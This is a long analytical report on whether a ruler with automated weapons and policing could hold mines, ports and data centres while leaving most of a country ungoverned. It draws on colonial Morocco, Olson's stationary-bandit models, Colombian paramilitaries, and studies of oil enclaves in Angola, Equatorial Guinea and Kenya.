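# Holding Enclaves and Neglecting the Rest: Could a Ruler with Automated Force Leave Most of a Country Ungoverned?

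## What it would mean to hold the valuable sites and neglect the rest

Most governments try to run all the territory they claim, though many manage only part of it. A ruler could also give up the rest on purpose. Suppose a country has a copper mine, a hydroelectric dam, a data centre and a deep-water port. Sensor towers and armed drones watch the four sites and the railway and power line that join them, and turn back anyone who approaches without clearance. The ruler exports copper by ship and computing services by submarine cable. The earnings pay for spare parts and for food for the few thousand people inside. Another fifteen million people live outside. The ruler doesn't tax them, and gives them no schools, clinics, courts, police or running water. The ruler leaves them alone as long as they stay away from the sites, the railway and the power line.

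No country fits that picture in full. Oil states and warlords have built parts of it with human guards, but human guards want pay, have relatives outside the guarded sites and sometimes change sides. Machines might remove those difficulties. Whether a ruler who had them would really leave most of a country ungoverned, and how the fifteen million would fare, are separate questions.

In this report, an enclave is a site or cluster of sites, cut off from the land around it, that a ruler guards and supplies because it yields income or power. The hinterland is all the territory and people outside the enclaves, including even an abandoned city of two million. Automated force means weapons, sensors and policing systems that need few or no human soldiers or police to carry out a ruler's orders. Rents are income from controlling a resource, such as oil, that needs little work from the population.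 (Economists often use the word more narrowly, for earnings above the minimum needed to keep a resource in use.) A rentier state lives mainly on rents and taxes its people little.

### Control without government

Coercive control is the ability to stop others from taking what one holds. A gang can have it over a street corner. Governing a territory means holding it and also providing courts, services, infrastructure and administration there. The cost of courts and clinics rises with the number of people who use them, while the cost of guarding depends mostly on the area guarded. Suppose each of the four sites is a circle ten kilometres across, 600 kilometres of railway and power line connect them, and the guards watch a strip two kilometres wide along the line. They would guard about 1,500 square kilometres, four-fifths of it along the line. In a country of 500,000 square kilometres, that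 is 0.3 per cent of the land. Because the routes are the exposed part, a ruler would prefer sites on the coast or sites that aircraft can supply.

The ruler can treat each district in one of four ways. The first is to govern it, which is expensive but worthwhile when the people there have something the ruler wants, such as taxes, labour or recruits. The second is to hold or punish the district by force without providing any services, which suits a ruler who fears the inhabitants or wants to take their crops or make them work. The third is to neglect the district, neither holding nor serving it, and to act there only when someone threatens an enclave. The fourth is to drive the people out or kill them. In *Seeing Like an Oil Company* (2005), the anthropologist James Ferguson cites an example from Sudan, where paramilitaries drove residents off land that advertisements for oil concessions described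 as uninhabited.

The boundaries between these choices are not sharp. Neglect in the strict sense leaves people free to farm, trade, organise and accept help from abroad. A ruler who blocks relief convoys or fences off the only river is using force on the hinterland, and has moved from neglect to policing without services. If an enclave's outer fence keeps moving outward, neglect gradually becomes expulsion. A ruler may also use all four policies at once in different parts of a country, and can switch a district from one to another in a week.

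Drones that make it cheap to guard a mine also make it cheap to patrol a slum, so cheap force does not by itself give a ruler a reason to neglect most of the country. A ruler with automated force might well control all of it without serving its people. Anyone who argues that automation leads to neglect has to explain why the ruler would not do this. The most likely explanation is that the hinterland holds nothing worth even a small expense and that its people cannot do much damage if left alone. Both claims are empirical, and the second has proved false before.

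### Useful and useless Morocco

The idea has a colonial precedent. France made Morocco a protectorate in 1912, and General Hubert Lyautey ran it as resident-general until 1925. An official French military history, *Les opérations militaires au Maroc* (1931), quotes his directive of December 1921, which divided the districts still resisting French rule into two groups. Lyautey called the first group *le Maroc utile*, useful Morocco, and held that France had to subdue it for the sake of Morocco's normal economic development and security. The occupation of the others could wait a very long time, though perhaps not forever, because they would settle down unaided or had no value. The aim was to limit the effort and bring troops home sooner. In 1924 Lyautey wanted the remaining unsubdued pockets kept "chloroformed", on condition that nobody disturbed them needlessly.

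The matching phrase, "useless Morocco", is harder to attribute to Lyautey, because the directive as quoted in the official history has only the first term. An opinion article in Morocco World News (2023) attributes both phrases to him and charges that France left the "useless" regions without any infrastructure. Ferguson, following the political scientist William Reno, attributes the continental version, *l'Afrique utile* and *l'Afrique inutile*, to French colonialism in general. The practice also occurred without the slogan, as in Chad. According to Country Studies' *French and Colonial Administration*, the French there lacked both the means and the wish to do more than keep up an appearance of order, and often neglected even that. Chad was never quite "useless" to them, though, because they wanted its cotton and labour.

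"Useful" also covered land needed for defense. Lyautey's plan included the southern slope of the Middle Atlas, which was difficult mountain country, because a line along the crest would shield central Morocco. An enclave needs surrounding land that brings in no revenue, and the ruler has to include that land when working out what it takes to hold the enclave.

Accounts differ on when the policy began. An American who observed the 1932 campaign, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, says Lyautey followed it almost from the start. HistoryNet's *Lyautey and the French Conquest of Morocco*, a review of William Hoisington's book of that name, presents it as the lesson of a seven-year war against the Zaian, a tribal confederation that killed more than 600 men of a single French column in 1914. The later date fits the 1921 directive better. Either way, the reason was cost. In 1932 France sent up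 to about 23,000 troops, more than one for every inhabitant, to take a block of the Grand Atlas that had little to sell. French commanders put its tribes at 15,000 to 20,000 people in all, though nomads and brigands from elsewhere had joined them.

Leaving such land alone was also dangerous. The U.S. Naval Institute account describes raids on the caravan routes from the unsubdued Tafilalet oases, and tribesmen from the Grand Atlas riding into pacified towns to seize Europeans for ransom. The more serious danger came from the Rif mountains in the north, inside the zone that Spain was supposed to control. Abd el-Krim routed a Spanish army there in 1921, captured some 20,000 rifles and nearly 400 guns, and built a state. When he attacked the French zone in the spring of 1925, Lyautey had forty battalions in the country, of which five were free to manoeuvre, as the military historian Porte recounts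 in *La manifestation d’une rupture ?* Paris had been withdrawing troops year after year. France eventually committed about 150,000 men against a core of loyal Rif fighters that never exceeded 20,000. Lyautey's successors then conquered the rest of the country, finishing in 1934.

The episode is good evidence that an organised rival can grow on ungoverned land and threaten the governed land. It is a weaker precedent for holding the mine and the dam. By Porte's figures, only a quarter to a third of Morocco was still unsubdued in 1924, so France held most of the country, whereas the imagined ruler holds a small part. France also governed the useful zone, with courts, ports, schools and a land registry. Lyautey meant to conquer the rest later, and was waiting mainly because he lacked soldiers.

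### The people a ruler needs

France recruited many of its soldiers from the people it was subduing. The French force that pushed its outposts south of the Fez–Taza road in 1920 had ten battalions, all native troops. By 1932 the army was also giving rifles and limited ammunition to men from districts that had only recently submitted. Some native soldiers deserted, and deserters were among the bands holding out in the Grand Atlas. A ruler who depends on human soldiers has to recruit them from some population, and they can leave.

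The same goes for other people rulers have needed. Workers produce what the ruler sells and can strike, taxpayers can hide their harvest, and officials can fail to keep the registers, move the money or pass on orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters who run the state and prevent uprisings, and who may abandon the leader, but that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would end that reliance. Rulers have long depended on other people, and ordinary people have got much of what they have from rulers because of that dependence.

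Automation would reduce some of these needs more than others. Rulers with oil stopped needing most taxpayers long ago, without automation. Mines, ports and data centres can already run with small staffs, and automation would shrink those staffs further. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if labour's share of income falls far enough, most income will come from rents on capital and land unless someone redistributes it. That would put many more rulers in the position of an oil state. A ruler who stops governing has little use for most officials, such as school inspectors, even without automation. The new effect of automation would be to replace soldiers and police, which oil never did.

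The ruler would still depend on staff to repair the machines and hold the passwords that command them, on foreign firms to sell the chips and spare parts, and on foreign customers to buy the copper. Instead of relying on a large population whose members each have little leverage, the ruler would rely on a small staff and a few suppliers with a great deal. This smaller group might be easier to keep content or to watch, but it might also be easier for others to bribe, and an outside power could stop the shipments.

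A ruler who no longer needs people might still govern them, because automation could remove a constraint on neglect without giving the ruler a motive for it. Pride, religion, family ties, foreign opinion and the fear of another revolt like Abd el-Krim's have all given rulers reasons to govern.

### How to judge stability and catastrophe

Two questions follow: how stable such rule would be, and how catastrophic.

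Stability means how long the ruler keeps the enclaves and what ends the arrangement. How it ends matters as much as when. If the head of security overthrows the ruler but keeps the enclaves fenced off, the people outside notice no difference. An army from abroad or from the hinterland could also take the enclaves, the ore could run out, or a supplier could cut off parts. The ruler might also go back to governing the hinterland, or conquer it as France did. By this definition, the Moroccan policy was only partly stable, because France kept the useful zone but its neglect of the rest ended within thirteen years of the directive.

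How catastrophic neglect is depends on how many people die or fall into poverty, and on whether anyone can reverse the harm. The measure for mortality is excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected under normal conditions. Suppose the fifteen million people in the hinterland had been dying at a rate of 8 per 1,000 a year, or 120,000 people. If the rate doubles after the ruler withdraws, there will be 120,000 excess deaths a year, or 1.2 million over a decade, even without any massacres.

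Whether the rate would double depends largely on what people relied on before. The Grand Atlas tribes grew their own wheat, kept herds, and had fought off the sultans for generations before they fought France. They were asking for something close to neglect. People in a city that relies on pumped water and imported grain would fare far worse, and more of the world now lives that way. So neglect is not necessarily a catastrophe, and some people would be better off neglected than policed. Any estimate of the harm has to be based on places where services actually stopped.

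Whether the neglect can be reversed is partly a physical question and partly a political one. Engineers can rebuild a water system in a few years if someone pays them, but nobody can give people back the years of school they missed as children. The political question is whether people outside the enclaves could ever again make a ruler serve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse judge the danger of a stable global tyranny by probabilities, so they count the loss even if a successful revolution remains possible but very unlikely. By the same standard, a remote chance of recovery in one country is not enough to call the harm reversible.

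Nobody has observed the full arrangement, so the evidence on both questions is indirect. Formal models work out when a ruler gains by governing a territory, but they rely on assumptions about costs and revenue that they cannot test. Field and historical studies describe life around guarded mines and oilfields, nearly always with human guards. Case histories of rulers who held a core and gave up the rest are the best source on how such rule ends, but there are few of them and historians tend to pick the dramatic ones. Statistical comparisons cover many more places, but have trouble separating the effects of neglect from the effects of whatever led rulers to neglect those places. Security systems now in use show what machines can guard and how many people are still needed to support them. Mortality surveys count deaths where a state has withdrawn, often during a war that was also killing people.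 The arguments about AI are the most directly relevant to the machine-guarded case, but they are based on the least observation.

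## Formal models of when a ruler gains by governing a territory

Economists have mostly asked the opposite question of why anyone who lives by force would provide courts and roads at all. The best-known answer, in Olson's (1993) *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, starts with China in the 1920s, when armed leaders held much of the country, taxed their territories heavily and kept much of the proceeds. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, also used his army against bandits, and most people in his territory seem to have much preferred him to them. Olson asked why victims would prefer a thief who stays and keeps taking from them to one who robs them and moves on.

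A roving bandit takes everything he finds and moves on, since the next bandit will get anything left behind. People who expect this produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who can keep rivals out of a territory, whom Olson called a stationary bandit, does better by taking a regular share and leaving the rest. His victims then have a reason to plant and build, and a share of their larger output is worth more to him than all of the smaller one. He will also pay for roads and judges as long as the extra tax covers the cost. Olson thought that most governments of large populations began this way rather than by agreement, because in a society of a million, each person bears the full cost of whatever they do for public order and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Economists have since tested the idea on armed groups in eastern Congo.

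The argument works only if the ruler expects to stay. A ruler who expects to last only a year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and so behaves like a roving bandit. The people must also produce something worth taking. Olson remarked that hunter-gatherers had little reason to conquer or enslave one another, because captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. The theory therefore already allows for people who are not worth ruling. Automation could add farmers and factory workers to that group, if a ruler's machines already made what they make. But it would also make guarding them cheaper, which would give the ruler more reason to govern them.

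### The ruler's share

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned the story into a mathematical model, which Azfar and McGuire (2001), in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate compactly. Let Y be the total output of the territory, T the tax rate and G the ruler's spending on public goods such as law, defense and infrastructure. Output rises with G. It falls as T rises, because heavy taxes discourage work. The ruler chooses T and G to make the surplus as large as possible:

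surplus = T × Y − G

The ruler raises the tax rate until a further rise would shrink output so much that revenue stopped growing. Because the ruler collects only a fraction T of any increase in output, the ruler spends on public goods until the last unit spent adds 1/T to output, which returns exactly one unit in tax. In Olson's example, the ruler takes a third of national income and stops spending when the last unit adds three units to it. The ruler would refuse a project that cost one unit and added two, even though the country would gain, because it would return only two-thirds of a unit in tax.

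A ruler with a smaller share refuses more often. Olson applied the same rule to American lobbies, which typically represent less than 1 per cent of the country's earning capacity. Such a lobby has no reason to stop seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains. A ruling majority behaves better than an autocrat because its members also earn wages and profits in the economy, so they lose more when output falls. An autocrat's soldiers and officials also have this wider stake in the economy, and automation would leave the autocrat with fewer of them to please.

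To add automation to the model, suppose a unit of tax is worth only a fraction v of its former value to the ruler, who now gets food, goods and computing from machines in the enclaves. The surplus becomes v × T × Y − G, and the ruler spends until the last unit of spending adds just 1/(vT) to output. With a tax rate of a third and v at a tenth, the ruler refuses any project that adds less than thirty times its cost to output. How far spending drops depends on how quickly returns diminish. If output rises with the square root of spending, a tenfold fall in v cuts spending a hundredfold and output tenfold.

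The condition for the best tax rate does not contain v, so the ruler keeps taxing at the old rate. People pay the same share of a smaller income and get almost nothing in return, which amounts to policing without services. Neglect never occurs in this model because the ruler has no reason to leave. Holding the land costs nothing, and people outside the ruler's control do no damage.

McGuire (2015) later showed that a more grasping government sometimes spends more on public investment, because its taxes can deplete the economy so badly that it invests to recover part of the loss. But a government does this only if it wants the tax base back.

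### A worked example

Adding the two missing costs lets the model include neglect as an option. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that people produce 120 if the ruler serves them and 20 if not, and the ruler takes half. Services cost 30. Holding the land costs 15, and leaving it ungoverned costs 10 a year in attacks on the enclaves. Governing then yields 60 − 30 − 15 = 15, policing without services yields 10 − 15 = −5, and neglect yields −10. The ruler therefore governs, for the reason Olson gave. The table shows how the results change as machines alter these values one after another.

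| Situation | Govern | Police without services | Neglect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 15 | −5 | −10 | Govern |
| People's output is worth a tenth as much to the ruler | −39 | −14 | −10 | Neglect |
| Holding the land also falls to 5 | −29 | −4 | −10 | Police |
| Better-guarded enclaves also cut attacks to 2 | −29 | −4 | −2 | Neglect |
| Services fall to 2 as well, with attacks back at 10 | −1 | −4 | −10 | Govern |

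Cheaper drones don't affect whether the ruler should govern a territory or just police it, because the ruler pays for force either way. Services are worth providing when the ruler's share of the extra output exceeds their cost. That share is initially worth 50 and services cost 30, so services stop being worthwhile once the value of the output to the ruler falls by 40 per cent.

The cost of force does determine whether the ruler polices or neglects the territory. At the original costs, the ruler polices without providing services only while output is worth between 50 and 60 per cent of its old value, and leaves if it is worth less. Once holding the land costs 5 and attacks cost 10, the ruler never gains by leaving, even if the people produce nothing the ruler wants. If the people have nothing to take, the ruler only has to compare the cost of holding them with the damage they would do if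 left alone. Neglect therefore requires machines that are better at protecting a mine than at patrolling a province. They may well be, because enclaves are small, though the same drones can also patrol towns.

The last row depends on cheap services. Software could plausibly make teaching, diagnosis and dispute resolution very cheap, though water mains and hospitals would still need pipes and buildings. At a service cost of 2, governing has the higher payoff (−1 against −2) even if attacks cost only 2. Services might also calm people. If clinics and courts reduced the cost of holding the land by more than they cost to run, governing would be better for the ruler than policing, even where output was worth nothing to the ruler.

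Automation favours neglect by making people's output less valuable and enclaves safer, but it also favours policing by making land cheaper to hold, and governing by making services cheaper. The result depends on how much each value changes, which cannot be derived from the model. After the value of output falls, every figure in the table is negative, so the ruler takes a loss under every option and covers it with enclave income.

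### Who would rule the neglected land

People might provide public goods for themselves if their ruler does not. Azfar and McGuire studied a province that an autocrat taxes but allows to run its own democratic government, and proved that this government would do nothing. Suppose the tax rate is again a third. One more unit of local tax costs residents three units: the tax itself, plus two units of after-tax income lost because higher taxes discourage work. Spending that unit on public goods raises output by three units, but residents keep only two of them, so they end up one unit worse off.

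That proof assumes that the autocrat still wants the province's output and has already funded every project returning more than three per unit spent. If v is a tenth, the autocrat funds only projects returning at least thirty. The first unit of local spending then adds about thirty, of which residents keep twenty, and it still costs them three. A local government would have many projects worth funding, and more if the ruler left altogether and stopped taxing. On this reasoning, people might do better under neglect than under a ruler who taxes them and gives nothing back.

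Olson's account is less hopeful. He thought bands of a few families could keep order by agreement but large populations could not, so someone with an armed following would probably take over. Where several such leaders each held separate territory, he expected a patchwork of small autocracies. Either a local democracy or a new stationary bandit could raise taxes and buy weapons, and the enclave ruler would then have an armed neighbour.

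### Why Colombia's government left armed groups in place

Incomes and schooling in Colombia rose for more than a century, but the state never gained control of all its territory. At the start of this century, perhaps 50,000 people belonged to the country's armed groups. The largest left-wing guerrilla force was the FARC. Landowners and drug traffickers had backed right-wing paramilitaries against guerrilla kidnapping and extortion, and most of these paramilitaries united in 1997 as a national organisation, the AUC. *The Monopoly of Violence* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos, 2013) argues that a government may gain by leaving armed groups where they are, in addition to the usual explanation that the state is too poor or the terrain too mountainous.

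In their model, a party in office faces an election in a country of N districts, some under paramilitary control. Voters in the free districts respond to what the parties offer. In the controlled districts the paramilitaries decide how people vote, and policy makes no difference. Both parties therefore design their policies for the free districts, and the controlled ones get fewer public goods. Before the election, the governing party decides which districts to retake. It retakes a district only if

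γ + φ(θ − m)R/N > 0

Here γ is the net gain from retaking the district: extra tax and security minus the cost of fighting. The governing party's expected lead there is θ in a free vote and m under paramilitary control. R is the value of holding office, and φ measures how much extra votes improve the chance of winning. If retaking a district would bring a net gain of 2 but lose votes worth 3, the government leaves it alone. The government has least reason to retake districts that would freely vote for the other side but where paramilitaries secure the vote for the government. The bargain breaks down if the armed group wants to take over the whole country, as the FARC did, because every district the group holds then puts the government in more danger.

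The data cover Colombian municipalities from 1991 to 2006. Acemoglu and colleagues measured paramilitary presence by attacks per 1,000 residents between 1997 and 2001, and counted the top quarter of municipalities as having high presence. The study compares voting before and after 2001, when AUC leaders and politicians signed a secret pact at Santa Fé de Ralito and the paramilitaries then began trying to influence national elections. Between 1991 and the elections of 2002 and 2006, the Senate vote share of new "third" parties, many with paramilitary links, rose by about 16 percentage points more in high-presence municipalities than elsewhere. These parties had averaged about 25 per cent of the vote nationally before the pact. With controls for poverty, land inequality, earlier voting and other differences, the gap was 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006. It had been about 2.5 points in 1994 and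 1998, so most of the change came after the pact.

The presidential results are more mixed. Álvaro Uribe, whose policies were close to what the paramilitaries wanted, won in 2002 and 2006. In 2006, his gain over Andrés Pastrana, the 1998 winner, was about 11 points larger in municipalities with a high paramilitary presence than elsewhere, or 6 points with controls. In 2002, the difference with controls was just over one point, too small to distinguish from zero, though a measure based on the number of attacks gives a clearer effect.

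The finding closest to neglect is that paramilitaries stayed more active where Uribe had won more votes. Among 319 municipalities with paramilitary attacks in 1999–2001, a ten-point higher vote share for Uribe in 2002 went with 0.014 more attacks per 1,000 residents in 2003–2005, against an average of 0.05 across the whole country. This link is only marginally significant. The estimates imply that it was about twice as strong where Pastrana had done 20 points worse than average in 1998, so that Uribe could expect little support in a free vote, as the model predicts. That difference becomes less certain with controls. The same test on earlier years, before the paramilitaries entered national politics, shows no such difference.

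Other evidence makes it hard to doubt that politicians dealt with paramilitaries. By May 2009 almost a third of Colombia's legislators were under investigation, under arrest or convicted over paramilitary links, and senators who got a larger share of their votes from paramilitary areas were more likely to be arrested. It is much less certain that the government spared paramilitaries in exchange for votes. Acemoglu and colleagues treat paramilitary presence as given and warn against reading their correlations as cause and effect. They found no direct evidence of a formal coalition, and Uribe later extradited 14 paramilitary leaders to the United States. Attacks are also an imperfect measure of control, since an unchallenged group may not need to attack anyone. The study tests the model's predictions about votes and persistence, but not its prediction that controlled districts get fewer services.

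If a ruler does not hold elections, the term containing votes drops out of the formula, and the ruler retakes every district where γ is positive. The paper makes this point about a "purely nondemocratic" government, but adds that even dictators need support. It notes that General Musharraf gave the tribal areas more seats in the National Assembly, which none of Pakistan's democratic governments did. An armed group might offer a dictator other things, such as a quiet border or a share of smuggling profits, but a ruler with automated force would need such favours less than most rulers.

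Automation again affects the remaining term, γ, in both directions, because it lowers both the tax a district yields and the cost of conquering it. Acemoglu and colleagues mention another deterrent to conquest: a dictator may not dare to build an army strong enough to conquer the periphery, for fear that it will turn on him. Reliably obedient machines would remove that fear and so favour conquest. The Colombian periphery did have a form of government. The paramilitary leader Salvatore Mancuso said that his side collected the taxes and delivered justice there, much as Olson would have predicted.

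### Rulers who live on rents

Another group of models deals with rulers whose money comes from oil, minerals or foreign aid. These models bear on automation because writers on AI often claim that it would affect rulers as oil does. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004), the ruler robs everyone and could not survive if everyone combined. Suppose farmers and miners could depose the ruler together but not separately. If the farmers propose it, the ruler taxes them punitively and gives the proceeds to the miners for staying loyal. The farmers foresee this and say nothing, and the miners stay quiet for the same reason. The ruler never has to pay the bribe but must be able to, and resource rents and aid help make that possible. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier find such rule more likely when the ruler has those funds, when the economy's average productivity is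 low, and when some groups are much more productive than others (because productive groups are harder to buy off).

In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2009), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith model a ruler who fears revolution. The ruler can calm people by providing more public goods, or cut the ones that help them organise, such as freedom of assembly and a free press. These cuts also harm the economy, but that matters less to a ruler whose revenue needs little labour. Rulers with oil or aid therefore tend to make the cuts, while other rulers tend to provide more public goods.

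In both models the ruler stays and suppresses the population, because he has reason to watch people who could rebel. Rents let him do without the people's prosperity, but they don't by themselves make leaving attractive, and leaving would give the farmers and miners a chance to meet.

*Resource curse in autocracies* (Zakharov 2018) models a dictator who divides a budget between personal security and the country's development. The dictator benefits from staying in office and also gets some satisfaction from a developed country, whether still in power or safely retired. Development matters more to a dictator who has lost office, because one who still enjoys the rewards of office gains less from a little extra. A resource boom lets the dictator buy a better chance of staying in office. Since losing office is then less likely, development matters less, and spending on it can fall even though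 the budget has grown. This happens when each extra unit of security improves the odds by roughly the same amount. Where courts, legislatures or term limits make each improvement more expensive than the last, the dictator spends some of the boom on development.

But once more spending can't make the dictator any safer, all further income goes to development. If automated force made complete security cheap, a ruler would reach that point early and have money left over for development. The model doesn't divide the country into enclaves and hinterland, though, so the dictator might develop only the port and the capital. The result also depends on assuming that the dictator places some value on the country's prosperity.

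A ruler's security can also conflict with growth. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, points out that Olson's theory assumes policy doesn't affect how long a ruler stays in office, so it cannot explain long-lived dictators with ruined economies. Some of them may stay in power because the economy is ruined. An official who runs a province well becomes a possible replacement, so rulers such as Mobutu in Zaire moved officials around and kept their tenure short and uncertain. Like roving bandits, these officials had little reason to encourage growth. In Debs's own models, rulers promote growth when they are militarily very weak or very strong, and hold it back when their strength is in between. If a ruler's machines made it impossible for any subordinate to take power, the ruler could safely let a province prosper, but would have reason to do so only if its prosperity were still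 worth something to the ruler.

### What the models leave out

The rulers in these models all weigh gains against losses, and most care only about money and survival. But Olson himself noted that the largest costs of autocrats come from their appetite for military power, international prestige and larger domains. A ruler with that appetite wants to hold the whole country, including the parts that lose money. In the worked example, when output has lost its value but nothing else has changed, policing costs only 4 more than neglect, so a ruler who would pay 5 a year to hold every district will police them all.

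Pity works in the same way but costs more to act on. In that situation governing costs 29 more than neglect, so the ruler would have to care a great deal about people of no use to the enclaves. If services cost 2 and holding the land costs 5, governing comes within 1 unit of neglect even if attacks cost nothing. A ruler with slight sympathy, or one who merely dislikes bad publicity, might then pay for clinics. Such differences may help to explain why Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both rich in oil, treated their people so differently. Ideology can have the opposite effect. A ruler who hates a minority may spend heavily on persecuting it, a motive the table leaves out.

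A ruler may also choose neglect by mistake, because a ruler with no officials in a place knows little about what is happening there. Suppose holding the land costs 5 and the ruler believes that attacks cost 2 a year when they really cost 10. The ruler chooses neglect and loses 10 a year, when policing would have lost 4. The error could last a long time, because the average cost of attacks includes both quiet years and rare disasters, such as Abd el-Krim's attack on the French in Morocco. An average of 10 a year might be a 1 per cent chance each year of losing 1,000. The ruler would then have about a three-in-four chance of going thirty years without such an attack and concluding that the hinterland is harmless.

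## Field and historical studies of enclaves and the land around them

The worked example assumed values for the damage that neglected people do to an enclave and the cost of holding their land. Anthropologists and historians have studied what determines both, mostly at oilfields and mines. The enclaves they describe usually belong to companies, which need a recognised government to sign their contracts.

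Ferguson wrote the best-known account partly to dispute a remark by the political scientist James Scott. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott argued that modern states standardise people's lives to try to make their subjects "legible", so that officials can count, map and tax them. He added that global capitalism was now doing the same on a larger scale. Ferguson countered that investors in Africa had mostly put their money into oil and minerals at a few guarded sites and ignored the land in between.

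### Investment that hops

Ferguson's clearest case is Angola, which was producing about a million barrels of oil a day, nearly all of it offshore. The government received around $5 billion a year, yet the country ranked 161st out of 173 on the UN's Human Development Index. The industry imported almost all its equipment and hired few Angolans, relying on foreign crews with short contracts. The crews lived in Malongo, a gated compound in Cabinda that still had land mines around it from the civil war. Helicopters carried them between the airport and the compound, so they never had to pass through the town. Ferguson wrote that capital "hops" from one secured point to another rather than flowing from London to Cabinda.

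Copper mining in Zambia had worked differently. Companies on the Copperbelt built towns for about 100,000 workers and provided housing, schools, hospitals, cinemas and social workers. The miners became skilled, well paid and unionised. After independence in 1964, the government needed support in the towns and could not ignore the mineworkers' union. In 1969 it took a 51 per cent share of the mines. The industry declined from the mid-1970s, and advocates of privatisation blamed the wages and services that older workers remember as the gains of the period.

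The contrast suggests that the fewer local workers a site needs, the less its owner builds around it. A company that needs a hundred thousand workers has to house them and keep them healthy, and once they live in one place they can strike or vote for more, whereas a company that needs a few hundred specialists can fly them in. Ferguson observed that mines were becoming more like oilfields as their technology advanced.

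The two cases differed in more than labour. Paternalist colonial companies built the Copperbelt towns, and a mildly socialist government then added to the miners' gains, while Angola's oil boom coincided with a war. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the number of jobs. A better test would follow several mines in one country, under one government, before and after they mechanised. Ferguson calls his account a highly simplified sketch and notes that nobody had yet done the detailed fieldwork in most places.

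Ferguson found that governments were giving up on running the land outside the enclaves, where aid agencies provided a patchwork of basic services. The agencies also weakened what government remained, because they paid better and hired away the most capable civil servants. People whom a ruler neglects may therefore still have some clinics, but they depend on foreign organisations that can leave. The people whom paramilitaries drove off Sudan's oil land did not get even these services, yet the country's economy grew by 8.1 per cent a year in the 1990s.

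Wars and bad government did not keep investors away. The five African countries that received the most foreign investment in 1994–96 were all in the "most risky" category of an OECD study, which Ferguson cites by way of William Reno. Angola, Congo-Zaire and Equatorial Guinea led the list. This does not mean that misrule attracts capital, since oil companies drill where there is oil, as Dick Cheney remarked in 1998 when he ran the oil-services company Halliburton, and oil money may have helped to make those governments bad. But it does suggest that a ruler can neglect most of a country without losing the investors who pay for the enclaves.

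Guarding such sites took many people. In Iraq after the American invasion, one private company, Erinys, had 14,000 guards protecting oil installations. Ferguson wondered whether that force might outlast both the occupation and its nation-building plans.

### The work of keeping a compound separate

*Walls and white elephants* (Appel, 2012) supplies some of the missing fieldwork, drawing on 14 months among oil managers, their families and local residents in Equatorial Guinea. The largest oil compound there generated enough electricity to supply the whole country around the clock. The Ministry of Finance in Malabo, the capital, was next door to Appel's home and lost power for days or weeks at a time. The oil companies shipped in food from Europe and the United States, used telephones with Houston area codes, treated their own sewage and had almost eliminated malaria inside the walls.

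Keeping the compounds separate from the country around them took constant effort. No Equatoguinean could live in one, whatever their rank in the company or the government. Local guards, maids, gardeners and office staff arrived on company buses in the morning and left in the evening. Visitors needed an invitation and handed over their passports at the gate. The compound on the mainland relied on outside roads, ports and airports, although the manager who oversaw its construction told Appel that it was "completely self-contained". Building it had taken a year and 800 temporary local workers, and dust had kept clogging the filters.

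It also relied on favours. One company was paying $700,000 a day to rent a drilling rig, so customs delays were expensive. Its country manager explained that a few phone calls to contacts in the Ministry of Mines would end them. Local people called the companies and the country's rulers *compinchados*, or accomplices. A ruler who owned the compound outright would not need to call the ministry, but would still need someone to run the port.

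In return, the government's standard contract required any company that found commercial quantities of oil to construct a "prestigious building" for its offices. The companies built these in Malabo II, a new district on the edge of the capital. Appel heard that each had to have at least six storeys, although some of the firms had ten or fewer staff in the country. Once a company had recovered the cost, the state would own the building and charge the company rent. Many of the new towers in the country had no water pipes, sewers or electrical wiring.

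Appel's explanation is partly practical. A tower needs one contract and a few months, while a water system needs a river intake, treatment, storage and pipes, and the work of several firms over years. A Spanish city planner described crews from different countries who used different measurements, broke up one another's roads and laid cables across one another's pipes. Towers also had a political use. When a US congressional report in 2004 accused President Obiang of stealing oil revenue, the government answered with 66 pages of charts and photographs of construction projects.

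This ruler does not quite fit a simple theory of neglect. Oil and gas provided 98 per cent of government revenue in 2008, so he had little financial need of his people. He still wanted to be seen building things for them, though the projects did little to meet their needs. The state kept control of Malabo without giving it reliable water or power, which is closer to policing without services than to neglect.

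### Turkana, where the walls did not hold

The main evidence against Ferguson's account comes from Turkana, a dry county in the far northwest of Kenya with about 855,000 people, most of them herders. Colonial and Kenyan governments had done little there, and aid organisations had provided relief since the 1930s. In 2012 the Anglo-Irish company Tullow Oil found oil in the county.

At first the operation looked like another Malongo. Enns and Bersaglio (2015), in *Enclave oil development and the rearticulation of citizenship in Turkana, Kenya*, called it an almost ideal type of enclave. Workers lived in gated camps and travelled in convoys from company airstrips. The companies set speed limits on the roads nearby and hired guards from the Kenya Police Reserve, the armed volunteers on whom residents also relied for protection. (Enns and Bersaglio also quote a researcher who had stayed in an oil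 camp in Chad and compared it to life on a submarine.)

Lind (2021), in *Enclaved or Enmeshed?*, reached the opposite conclusion. The oil companies could not advance by walling themselves off, because they had to deal with local networks of influence, which had become more important as Kenya passed powers down to its counties. In *When Pastoralism Meets Oil*, Lind describes politicians and elders who set up their own companies to bid for oil contracts, and newer activist groups that challenged them.

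These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A company can fence a camp, but its wells and roads are on grazing land, and it needs somebody's consent to use them. Enns and Bersaglio themselves describe public meetings at which residents demanded water, jobs and local purchasing in return for letting exploration begin. One lakeside village had long asked the state for safe water and got nothing, until an oil company spent about $200,000 on a water project there. People who lived far from the drilling didn't have this leverage, and women had little say in the meetings.

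Land was a separate grievance. A DevNet policy brief blames the project's poor results for residents on decisions that distant outsiders made before local people had secure land rights. Mkutu and Mdee (2020), in *Conservancies, conflict and dispossession*, warn that the changes under way could increase inequality and violence.

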